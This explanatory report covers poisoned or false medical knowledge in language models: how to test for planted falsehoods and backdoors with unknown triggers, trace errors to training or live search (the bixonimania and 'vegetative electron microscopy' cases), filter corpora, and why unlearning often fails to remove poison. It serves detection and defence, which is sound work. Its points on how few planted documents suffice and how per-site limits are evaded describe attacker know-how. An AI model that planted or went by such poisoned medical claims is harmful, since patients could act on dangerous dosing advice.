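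The prompts shouldn't contain the correct fact. When Tian and Rizoiu put the correct legal distinctions in the prompt, the false arrest claims disappeared from all 12 answers. The tester should also turn off live search, because it could supply the correct fact.

The tablet question works because the correct answer is 24, while a model that calculates for daily doses would answer 168. Testers could also ask how many 2.5 mg tablets make up a 15 mg dose. The answer is six whether the patient takes the drug daily or weekly, so a wrong answer would indicate a problem with arithmetic, not specifically with methotrexate.

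Clinicians should mark the answers without knowing which model produced them. They should mark each claim separately and put unclear answers in their own category. If the tester can see the model's probabilities, recording how much more probable the true answer is than the false one is also useful.

The best comparison is a clean copy of the same model, given the same amount of training on truthful text about methotrexate, but usually only the developer could make one. A hospital could instead use an earlier version or another company's model, and ask both models similar questions about methotrexate and several other drugs. If the suspect model does worse only on methotrexate, general weakness probably isn't the reason. But two models trained on the same web pages may share a false belief, so the pharmacist's list is still needed even when their answers agree.

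The test produces 300 answers for each fact, counting the 100 summaries towards all five facts. If a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent answers include none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But repeated answers to the same prompt may be nearly identical. In the worst case, the test has only 60 independent answers per fact, and finding no dangerous answers would rule out only error rates above about 5%.

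Comparing two models can take more answers. Suppose the suspect model makes an error 4.8 percentage points more often than the clean one, the increase Alber and colleagues found at their lowest poisoning dose. If the clean model makes the error 1% of the time, about 220 answers from each model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the clean model's rate is 20%, it takes about 1,200 from each. It therefore helps to count a specific error that clean models rarely make, such as implying a daily dose, rather than everything a clinician might call harmful. Two models would produce 2,200 answers in all, which one person could read in about 37 hours at a minute each.

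### What the test can't find

The test could easily miss a planted falsehood about something outside the five facts. If it does find a false belief, it doesn't show where the belief came from.

The most serious gap in testing is a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Even thousands of good answers about methotrexate would be no evidence against one, and it can survive post-training. Testers can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and testing a thousand of them a second would take more than 30,000 years. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested several search methods on about 800 models with backdoors. No method reliably exposed every backdoor, and the most successful one searched a list to which the researchers had added the real trigger.

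A tester can at least use inputs with the record formats, abbreviations and clinic names that the model will receive when deployed. This could expose a trigger that occurs often in ordinary use, but probably not one that an attacker chose because nobody would type it by accident.

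## Tracing a false medical answer to training or to live search

When a chatbot gives a false answer, the error usually has one of three sources, each with its own remedy:

| Source of the error | Who can fix it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own text, such as a referral letter with the wrong dose | The user | Correct the text and ask again |
| Live search | The owner of the web page, or the company that runs the chatbot | Correct or remove the page, or exclude it from the search |
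| Training | The model's developer | Train the model further, or build a new one from a corrected corpus |

### How to tell them apart

Suppose a chatbot recommends Glucarel, the invented diabetes supplement from the earlier example. The tester should first save the whole conversation, including any uploaded files, the date, the model's name and the links in the answer. The tester should then ask the question again in a new conversation that doesn't mention Glucarel, with memory of earlier conversations turned off. If Glucarel no longer comes up, the name probably came from the user's own text.

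If Glucarel does come up, the tester can turn off live search and compare the answers. If the chatbot mentions Glucarel in 18 of 20 answers with search on and in none of 20 with search off, live search is the likely source. Training could still be the source, because a model that mentions Glucarel 14% of the time would leave it out of all 20 answers about one time in 20. If the mentions are just as frequent without search, they probably come from training. Some chatbots don't let users turn off search, but many developers also offer their models through a programming interface where search is optional.

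Links help too, but the tester has to open them because models sometimes make up references. If a linked page recommends Glucarel, live search at least contributed to the answer. Training may also have contributed, because a model that had already learned about Glucarel could have put the name in its search query. A lack of links is weak evidence against live search, since a chatbot may not list every page it fetched.

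If the first page about Glucarel went online after a model's training cut-off, the date of the newest text in its training data, the model can't have learned the name in training. Anthropic publishes two dates for its models, one up to which their knowledge is most extensive and one for the training data as a whole, and the tester needs the second. A release date is a poor substitute because it can be months later than the cut-off. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, almost five months after its stated cut-off of December 1, 2025.

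If the page is older than the cut-off, the tester can look up its address in Common Crawl's index and use infini-gram to search open corpora for the phrase. Finding the page shows only that developers could have trained on it. Not finding the phrase is strong evidence against training only if the model's whole corpus is public.

Some false answers have no source. If a user asks what Glucarel is, a model may guess from the name that it lowers blood glucose. To check, the tester can ask about a second invented name that has never appeared online. If the model describes both products with equal confidence, it is probably guessing.

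### An invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania to show students how text gets from the web into a chatbot's answers. In this made-up condition, too much blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she started from Common Crawl, which she describes as the source of most training data. She put the word in blog posts and preprints, without a mass campaign, and was surprised at how quickly chatbots picked it up.

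Her explanation implies that the models learned about bixonimania in training. The dates make that very unlikely for the first answers:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 20 to March 5 | Common Crawl copies pages for a crawl that it releases on March 11 |
| March 15 | Two blog posts about bixonimania appear on the website Medium |
| April 12 to 25 | Common Crawl copies pages for its next crawl |
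| April 13 | Microsoft's chatbot Copilot describes bixonimania as a real condition |
| April 26 | The first fake preprint appears |
| May 1 | Common Crawl releases the April crawl |
| May 6 | The second fake preprint appears |
| May 18 to 31 | Common Crawl copies pages for a crawl that it releases on June 3 |

The February/March 2024 crawl ended ten days before the blog posts appeared (Common Crawl, *February/March 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2024). The April crawl could have included the posts, but *April 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez, 2024) announced its release 18 days after Copilot's answer. The April crawl ended the day before the first preprint appeared, so the May crawl is the first that could have included either preprint (Common Crawl, *May 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2024).

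Even if Microsoft copied the blog posts with its own crawler, it would still have had to filter the text, train a model on it and put that model into Copilot within 29 days of the posts appearing. The model would also have had to learn the condition from two posts among billions of pages. In Anthropic's experiment, even 100 planted documents were too few to create a simple backdoor reliably.

Live search explains the speed much better than training does. Microsoft built Copilot around its search engine, Bing, and search engines can add new pages within days. Because the word was new, a search for it would have found little besides Osmanovic Thunström's posts.

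The Greek newspaper *To Vima* gives an exact date only for Copilot's answer. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* places answers from Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT in the same month, which is still before Common Crawl released the April crawl.

Some answers are better evidence than others that a model drew on the planted text. Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", which a model could have made up from the name alone. Gemini's answer that blue light causes it is harder to explain as a guess, unless the user had mentioned blue light. According to Smithsonian magazine, some answers named the disease in response to questions about eyelid colour and blue light that didn't mention it. A model could hardly have invented the same name by chance, so those answers must have drawn on the planted text.

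Live search is the most likely explanation, but it is unproven without the links and search settings for each answer. Osmanovic Thunström mentions that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet. The search engine Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000 people. That figure does not appear in the second preprint, but it may come from one of the blog posts, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?"

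The user's own text also affected the answer. When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses.

### From a joke preprint to a medical journal

A careful reader would have noticed that the fake preprints were a joke. The second preprint describes "fifty made-up individuals", and its acknowledgements include thanks to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. It also sorts patients into skin types Q to Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI.

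A paper citing the second preprint still appeared in the medical journal *Cureus* on November 27, 2024. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India. When discussing screen time, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cite the preprint.

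*Cureus* retracted the paper on March 30, 2026, after the journal *Nature* asked about it. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the retraction notice, which gives the reason as three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease". According to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*, the editors no longer trusted the work's accuracy or provenance. Eleven days later, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for 23 months, for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

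Osmanovic Thunström thinks the *Cureus* paper made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have compared answers from before and after its publication. The paper did give the false claim a new route into training data. PubMed Central holds the article, so a snapshot taken in the 16 months before the retraction could include the claim without a warning. Dates alone therefore can't rule out training as the source of chatbot answers from 2025 or 2026.

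### Changing answers in 2026

In March 2026, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, it described the disease as real. A model's parameters don't change from one conversation to the next, so the reversal doesn't show that it had learned anything. ChatGPT's search may have found different pages, OpenAI may have switched models, or the answer may have changed because tokens are chosen randomly. OpenAI said its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information, which doesn't explain where the false answers came from.

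*Nature* published its article about the experiment on April 7, 2026. Later that month, reporters for Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes. None mentioned bixonimania. When the reporters asked directly whether it could be the cause, all three answered that it wasn't a real disease. If those answers relied on the *Nature* article, the chatbots must have found it through live search, because even GPT-5.5 had a training cut-off more than four months before the article was published.

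In May, about a month after the *Nature* article, ChatGPT told the Hindustan Times columnist that it didn't recognise the term "bixonimania", and suggested a typing error, internet slang or a joke. This answer probably came from the model alone rather than from live search, because a search would easily have found the news coverage. If so, the model hadn't learned bixonimania as a disease, or not strongly enough for it to appear in this answer. This is only one answer, but it is closer to a test with search turned off than the other published examples are.

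### A nonsense phrase learned in training

There is much better evidence that models learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in training. The phrase sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two unrelated mistakes.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" first arose from a digitisation error, when software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next in two papers from the 1950s. Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 also used the phrase in English, probably through a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real and very common technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

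A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and commented on it online in November 2022 (Retraction Watch, 2025). Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research, then found it in several more papers and suggested that it came from a scan of a 1959 article. He suspected that an AI model had learned the phrase and produced text that other papers copied. That could explain some of the later papers, but translation better explains those from 2017 and 2019, which predate GPT-3.

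Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The 17 most likely continuations from GPT-3.5, a later version, were all the nonsense phrase. The researchers also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

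GPT-3 had no live search, so it couldn't have fetched the phrase from a web page. The snippets may have made GPT-3 more likely to produce the phrase, but they didn't have the same effect on GPT-2 or BERT. This is strong evidence that GPT-3 learned the phrase in training.

The evidence for where the phrase came from is weaker. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. But GPT-3 is also more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, and larger models can memorise more rare phrases, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the extra data from that of model size.

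By early 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers, according to Google Scholar. Elsevier at first defended one of them, telling Retraction Watch that the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction. News articles about the mistake now contain the phrase too, so anyone counting it in a newer corpus has to separate pages that repeat the error from pages that explain it, and the same applies to bixonimania.

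### False claims in the user's own text

A user can also introduce an error unknowingly, for example by asking a chatbot to summarise a hospital letter that contains a wrong recommendation. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues measured how often models accept such errors.

They took false claims from three kinds of text, which HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes:

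- discussions from public forums and social media
- real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation added
- 300 invented patient cases that doctors had checked

The researchers presented each claim once in neutral wording and ten times with a faulty argument, each of a different kind, such as circular reasoning. They recorded whether the model accepted the claim and whether it pointed out the fault in the argument. Most reports of the study give figures of 20 models and more than three million prompts, but Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the researchers' own institution, gives nine models and more than a million.

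With neutral wording, the models accepted about a third of the false claims overall and nearly half of those in discharge notes. They accepted only 9% of those written in the casual style of a Reddit health forum, according to Science-Based Medicine. Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with some exceptions.

Dennstädt concludes in *Medical False Statements* that models are more likely to accept claims from doctors than from social media. Clinical wording probably does make a false claim more persuasive, but the design can't show how much of the difference it explains, because the forum posts and the discharge notes contained different claims. Many health myths on Reddit are well known, and a model's training data may include plenty of text that refutes them. A false recommendation written for one patient's discharge note would not have been refuted there, so a model might accept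 it more often even in casual language. A fairer test would put the same claim in both styles.

Most of the faulty arguments made the models less likely to accept a claim, perhaps because bad reasoning made the whole text look suspicious. Appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments (warnings that one small step will lead to disaster) made the models more likely to accept it.

These results may also apply to pages fetched by live search. Omar told *Nature* that models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it looks like a medical study than when it looks like a social media post. That may have made models more likely to elaborate on the fake preprints later, but it can't explain Copilot's answer of April 13, when only blog posts were available.

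If a hospital finds that a summary repeats a false claim from a patient's record, it should correct the record and check other summaries based on that record. Retraining the model would leave the error in the record, where the next doctor could read it.

### Has anyone poisoned a released model's medical knowledge?

Nobody has publicly documented a case of someone deliberately changing a released model's medical knowledge by planting text in its training data. Bixonimania comes closest, and the Hindustan Times column calls it data poisoning. Osmanovic Thunström planted false text to influence chatbots, but nobody has shown that it changed a model's parameters. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" almost certainly did change a model's parameters, but by accident. Alber and colleagues deliberately planted medical falsehoods, but only in models they trained for their own experiment.

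The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A company selling a useless supplement has no reason to announce that it wrote its web pages for language models. Bixonimania was easy to trace because its inventor chose a unique word and explained what she had done. A planted claim about a real drug would be harder to trace because it would use the same words as thousands of legitimate pages.

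Outsiders could still check whether bixonimania reached the training data of one open model, Olmo 3. Its web text comes from 104 Common Crawl crawls. The May 2024 crawl was the 100th, so at least four of them must be later. A tester could search the model's public corpus for "bixonimania", then ask the model about pink eyelids with live search turned off.

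## Cleaning a corpus before training

A developer can remove some false medical text before training, but no single check finds all of it. It makes sense to run the quickest checks first, because they leave fewer documents for the slower ones to process.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record each document's source and check its hash | Files that someone changed after their release | Text that was already false at the source | Very little computing |
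| 2. Match papers against a retraction list | Papers that journals have retracted | Bad papers that nobody has retracted | A database search for every new snapshot |
| 3. Label old books with their year | Obsolete advice in dated texts | Old remedies on modern web pages | Slightly more text to train on |
| 4. Remove comments or filter them separately | Claims that strangers post on other people's pages | False articles | Loss of patients' own language |
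| 5. Compare copies of a page over time | Text that appears between two crawls | Text already in the first copy | Storing and comparing many crawls |
| 6. Limit what one site or author contributes on a rare topic | A single prolific source | An attacker with many sites | Loss of text from good specialist sites |
| 7. Check medical claims with a language model | Claims that contradict established medicine | Subtle errors and claims about unknown products | Computing, and many false alarms |

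Researchers have published measurements for hashes, retraction matching and model-based checks. They have tested date labels only in prompts. The measures for comments, changed pages and prolific sites are still proposals.

### Files, papers and dates

Without provenance records, a developer can't tell which documents are comments, old books or retracted papers. Langlais and colleagues give the source address and licence for the vast majority of Common Corpus. CISA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance on AI data in general from security agencies in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Its best practices include digital signatures and provenance tracking, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

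A hash check shows only that a file matches its published hash, so an attacker who controls the download page could replace both. A digital signature also shows who released the file. Either check would detect a copy of PG-19 with one altered dose, but not a fraudulent paper in PubMed Central, because the fraud is in the original file.

Filtering a corpus against retraction lists would remove many papers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, the scientific part of the Dolma corpus, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. It contained about 12,200 of them, almost a third. For health and biology, the share was 48%. In a sample of 145 of these papers, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus.

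The search compared only titles and years, which takes little compute, and 145 of 150 matches in a test sample were correct. At that rate, a developer would remove about 420 papers by mistake along with the 12,200. This probably does little harm, since Gracia reports that about 3% of matches are to another publication of the same work. The AI model Claude, not a person, judged whether the matches were correct.

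Deleting every retracted paper also removes some accurate ones. The retraction notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matched papers and paper mills or manipulated peer review for 22%. But they cite plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, and a plagiarised paper can still be accurate. The Retraction Watch database lists the reasons for retraction, so a developer could keep the papers retracted for plagiarism or duplication and delete the rest.

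Papers that rely on retracted work are harder to find. In a separate sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that 53% had been cited by other works at least a year after retraction. Removing a retracted trial from the corpus would leave behind any review based on it. To find those reviews, the developer would need an outside citation index, because nearly all reference lists have been removed from peS2o.

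It is also unclear how much this cleaning improves a model. Gracia mainly studied EU law. A public training dataset still contained 95.5% of the errors that officials had later corrected and that the search could test. A model trained on a collection that includes this dataset preferred the uncorrected wording in 53.0% of test pairs, compared with 54.6% for the model it started from, so the outdated text had no visible effect in that test.

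Date labels did much better, though only in prompts. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger ones mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and a note saying whether it was the original or a correction, those four models were right at least 99% of the time and the smallest was right 65%.

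This test was easy because the prompt identified one version as a correction. In training, a model would have to learn for itself that a remedy labelled 1861 is a poor guide to treatment today. A developer who tries this should repeat the year at the start of every passage, since most passages from a book don't include its title page. With passages of 2,048 tokens, a ten-token label would add only about 0.5% to the text.

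### Comments, changed pages and prolific sites

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments from web pages or filter them more strictly. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Finding the comments should be feasible because 85.2% of the pages with comments used the blogging software WordPress, so rules written for WordPress would cover most of them.

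Removing user text can also remove most of the documents that use some clinical abbreviations. *Diagnosing our datasets* looked at where Dolma's documents with clinical abbreviations came from. Patient forums supplied only 1% or 2% of the relevant documents for a typical abbreviation, but 61% of those that use "Abx" for antibiotics and 56% of those that use "BM" for breast milk. A developer could strip comments and keep forums, but then an attacker could post in the forums instead.

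Stripping comments would also leave most of the existing misinformation in place, because the documents in Dolma that support disputed medical claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from different crawls and flagging any new user text. This would work only for pages with an earlier copy, and about a third of the pages in a typical crawl have none. Extending the comparison to whole articles would also flag corrections, so if a hospital corrected a wrong dose, a developer who rejected every recent change would keep the error.

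Limiting each site's contribution matters most for rare topics. Suppose a corpus has 400 accurate documents about a rarely used drug, two from each of 200 websites, and an attacker adds 250 false ones on five websites. The false documents make up 38% of the total. A limit of three documents per site would leave 15 false documents, just under 4% of the new total, and remove no accurate ones.

The same limit would barely affect an attacker who left one comment on each of 250 sites. A network like Pravda, with more than 190 websites, could still contribute about 570 documents. Limits on authors are even easier to avoid, since anyone can invent a name. For some rare diseases, the best source is a single charity or specialist clinic, so the developer would need a list of exceptions.

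Some evidence suggests that reducing the share of false documents helps. *Diagnosing our datasets* found that how often models supported a disputed claim was more closely related to the share of documents supporting it than to their number. The paper covered only 12 claims, so the relationship is uncertain, but it suggests that developers should keep pages that debunk a myth and might even add more.

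### Checking facts with a model

A language model can try to compare each medical claim with the evidence. The main difficulty is that planted documents are so rare. Suppose a developer runs a fact checker over ten million medical documents, of which 250 are planted. The checker catches 90% of the planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones:

| | Planted documents | Sound documents |
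|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 225 | About 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 25 | About 9.9 million |

Only about one in 445 flagged documents is planted. If clinicians spent ten minutes on each, they would need about 16,700 hours to review them all, or more than eight working years for one person.

The developer could instead delete everything the checker flags. That would remove only 1% of the medical text, but the errors wouldn't be spread evenly. A checker is more likely to flag an article that quotes a myth to refute it, or one that reports a new finding, than a routine page about blood pressure.

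Adding a second checker and reviewing only the documents that fail both checks would reduce the clinicians' work. If the second checker had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, only about 1,000 sound documents and 200 planted ones would fail both. Clinicians could review those in 200 hours, but about 48 planted documents would remain in the corpus instead of 25. In practice, two language models trained on similar web pages would probably make many of the same mistakes.

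A false-alarm rate of 1% may also be optimistic. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested 21 language models on 390 Reddit posts about cancer. The two selected models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash, each caught 98% of the misinformation, with an F1 score of about 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of misinformation caught and the share of flags that are correct, so about 82% of flags were correct and nearly one in five was wrong. Even if only a tenth of the posts were misinformation, the models would have wrongly flagged more than 2% of the other posts.

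*An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (2025) reports similar accuracy, with a language model and human annotators disagreeing on 6 of 100 Reddit posts. Both tests used social media posts. A planted article that looks like a research paper and changes one dose would probably be harder to catch.

Some developers already score medical text in bulk. *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet* describes 25 billion tokens of web text that a language model rated for medical relevance, factual precision and safety. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the safety ratings. Given one text that the large model had rated safe and one it had rated unsafe, the small model would rank the first as safer about 96% of the time. This figure measures agreement with the large model, whose ratings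 could be wrong.

The best figures on the computing needed to filter a corpus come from a filter built for another purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. A keyword search first approved more than 90% of the documents, and a small classifier then checked the rest, which each contained at least two listed terms. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

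A medical developer could copy this design, using drug and disease names as keywords, but would need a larger model or a reference source to detect false claims, which would cost more. O'Brien and colleagues only had to recognise a topic, whereas two articles that disagree about a dose share a topic and almost all their words.

The 25 planted documents left in the example would hardly matter for diabetes in general, but they could be the only ones in the corpus about an invented supplement such as Glucarel. According to *Diagnosing our datasets*, methods for detecting subtle false medical claims in training corpora are under-explored. The paper suggests adapting the fact-checking programs that researchers built for COVID-19.

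### A small vetted corpus or a filtered web corpus

A developer could train on a smaller collection from trusted medical sources instead of cleaning the web. People still couldn't read the whole collection, since one person would need about 625 working years to read 25 billion tokens.

Clinicians can review datasets much smaller than a pretraining corpus. For *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), they reviewed 25,000 answers to patients' questions after GPT-5.6 Sol had revised them for safety. That is enough to be useful for post-training, but a corpus of ten million documents would contain 400 times as many texts, most of them longer. In pretraining, "vetted" therefore usually means that experts chose the sources, not that they checked each document.

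Each bad document also makes up a larger share of a small corpus. If 250 false articles of 600 tokens each got into a 25-billion-token medical corpus, they would make up 0.0006% of it. In Dolma 3 Mix, they would make up 0.0000025%, less than a two-hundredth of that share. If the number of documents matters more than their share, as it does for simple backdoors, the larger corpus has no such advantage.

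The other disadvantage is lost coverage. *Diagnosing our datasets* reports that research papers supplied a third to a half of the documents explaining a typical clinical abbreviation, so a corpus of papers alone would lose at least half of them. Some hospital language is already rare in public text. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appeared more than 10,000 times in one set of hospital notes but in only about 12 documents in Dolma.

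*Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes using small models to find and score medical web pages. Its developers considered web text alone insufficient for an expert-level model, so they also had medical experts choose papers, textbooks, guidelines and real cases.

A stricter compromise would be to remove all medical text from the web pages and include it only from chosen sources. *DETER* (2026), which studied how to keep a model from acquiring medical knowledge, suggests that a model could catch up quickly. Its largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of PubMed text to predict it as well as an unfiltered model. But a model that predicts journal prose well may still give unsound advice, and any filter misses some documents.

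Models trained on more selectively chosen text can perform well, at least by older standards. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on the openly licensed text of the Common Pile. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size with similar training budgets. This result is encouraging for developers who want to publish their whole corpus, but openly licensed text can still contain false medical claims.

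Further training on medical text has mixed results. *Diagnosing our datasets* asked models to expand 100 abbreviations from hospital notes. Meditron 70B got 81% right, compared with 73% for the Llama 2 model it was built on. OpenBioLLM 70B got 80%, slightly less than the 83% of the newer Llama 3 model it was built on.

The medical models weren't clearly better at rejecting false claims either. When asked directly whether there was evidence for each of the 12 disputed claims, general models supported the claim in 10% of answers and medical models in 17%. When the question assumed the claim was true, the figures were 31% and 27%. With so few claims, these differences could be due to chance. All the medical models had started from general ones, so they may also have kept false claims learned from the web.

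None of these comparisons isolates the effect of vetting. That would require pretraining two otherwise identical models, one on vetted medical text and the other on filtered medical text from the web, and testing how often each repeats false medical claims. Until someone runs that experiment, the best guess is that a general chatbot needs the web's coverage, with vetted text added late in training, where it has more influence. A tool with a narrow job, such as summarising drug labels, would lose less by training on a small vetted corpus.

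### When someone finds poison after training

The surest remedy is to delete the planted documents and retrain the model from scratch. It is also the most expensive, and it works only if the developer has found nearly all the poison. In experiments described in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, 1% of the training data was manipulated, and retraining after removing 80% of the manipulated examples still didn't remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the remaining poison teaches the new model the same behaviour.

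A web attacker would probably poison far less than one percent of the data, so a few missed documents may matter less in a real corpus. A developer should still search for reworded versions of the planted claim before paying for a second training run.

Correcting the model with further training costs much less, but in the experiments described earlier it worked better against planted brand preferences than against false medical articles. After this training, a model may state the correct fact but still make wrong decisions that depend on it.

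The third option, called unlearning, is meant to remove the influence of particular examples without full retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. None removed every kind of poison as well as retraining did.

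The simplest of the eight methods is to continue training on the clean data, and how well it works depends on the type of poison. In one experiment, poison meant to make an image classifier worse at everything had reduced its accuracy to 81.7%. Continued training raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. But the method usually failed against poison aimed at particular inputs, which is more like a planted claim about one drug.

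Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that clean examples don't reverse. They tested this explanation only on very simple models. The language model they used was a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on film reviews. Because it was small and trained for a different task, the results may not apply to a chatbot's medical knowledge.

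*Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that one method removed a backdoor when the researchers could identify only 10% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster developed an improved version, which reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. In image tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the original method failed against other kinds of poison.

A developer who tries unlearning needs to test whether the poison still affects the model's behaviour. A common check is whether an outsider can still tell that particular examples were in the training data, but most of the eight methods did well on that check even though the poison still affected the model.

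A developer could presumably also edit the trained model to replace a single planted claim with the truth. Researchers have used the same technique to insert false biomedical facts, changing about 1% of a model's parameters. The edited model would need the full test described earlier, not just a direct question.

Removing text before training seems to last longer than suppressing knowledge afterwards. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with post-training safeguards. But they could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. A developer who removes Glucarel from the corpus therefore also has to keep pages promoting it out of live search results.

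## What a hospital or other buyer can check

A hospital that buys a chatbot can rarely see the training text, so it can't search it for retracted papers or obsolete remedies. It can check the model's answers and ask the supplier for records of where the text came from. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives a reason to do both: if a poisoned model passes the standard tests, staff who later notice harmful answers may suspect an attack on the running system when the fault arose in training.

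The single-drug test described earlier suits the weeks before a purchase. Once the tool is in use, it answers questions on thousands of subjects, too many for a pharmacist to write out the correct answers beforehand. Alber and colleagues therefore built a program that compares each answer with a database of medical facts.

### Looking up each claim in a knowledge graph

The database is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triplets such as "metformin, may treat, type 2 diabetes". Alber and colleagues used BIOS, a graph that other researchers' software had compiled from PubMed abstracts and PubMed Central articles. They removed synonyms, which left 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes how the program handles an answer:

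1. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rewrites the answer's medical claims as triplets. It leaves out vague terms such as "a medication".
2. A small language model called MedCPT converts each term into a list of 768 numbers. Terms with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the program can match "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma" if the graph uses only that name.
3. The program looks for the matched triplet in the graph.
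4. If the original claim was a denial, the program reverses the result.
5. The program flags any claim that fails.

The paper's own example concerns hemorrhagic stroke, which is caused by bleeding. Aspirin can make bleeding worse.

| Step | False claim: "Aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke" | True claim: "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet from the answer | aspirin, treats, hemorrhagic stroke | aspirin, does not treat, hemorrhagic stroke |
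| Closest wording in the graph's terms | aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke | aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke |
| Lookup | Not in the graph, so false | Not in the graph, so false |
| Denial? | No | Yes, so the result becomes true |
| Outcome | Flagged | Passes |

Alber and colleagues added the reversal because the matching software tended to pair a denial with its opposite. But the program treats any link missing from the graph as false, so it accepts any denial of a missing link, which can be dangerous. If a drug can cause liver failure and the graph doesn't include that fact, the sentence "This drug does not cause liver failure" passes. Some of the false articles in the poisoning experiment played down risks in this way.

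Triplets of this kind also don't include doses. The potentially fatal advice to take methotrexate every day would probably become "methotrexate, may treat, rheumatoid arthritis", which is medically correct. Advice to "stop your medication" names no drug, so GPT-4 would leave it out.

### How many false alarms to expect

The screen flagged 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%, according to the abstract of *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. F1 combines recall (R), the share of harmful passages that the screen flags, with precision (P), the share of flagged passages that are harmful. Precision was 80.3%, so F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857.

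A hospital also needs to know how often the program flags a sound answer. The precision, recall and overall accuracy of 78.1% together imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the program flagged about 56% of the sound ones. A high F1 score is easy to get with so many harmful passages, since a program that flagged every passage would have scored 83%.

Most answers in a clinic should be sound, so the table assumes that 5% are harmful. It also assumes that the program's error rates stay the same.

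| | 1,000 test passages | 1,000 answers in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 657 | 46 |
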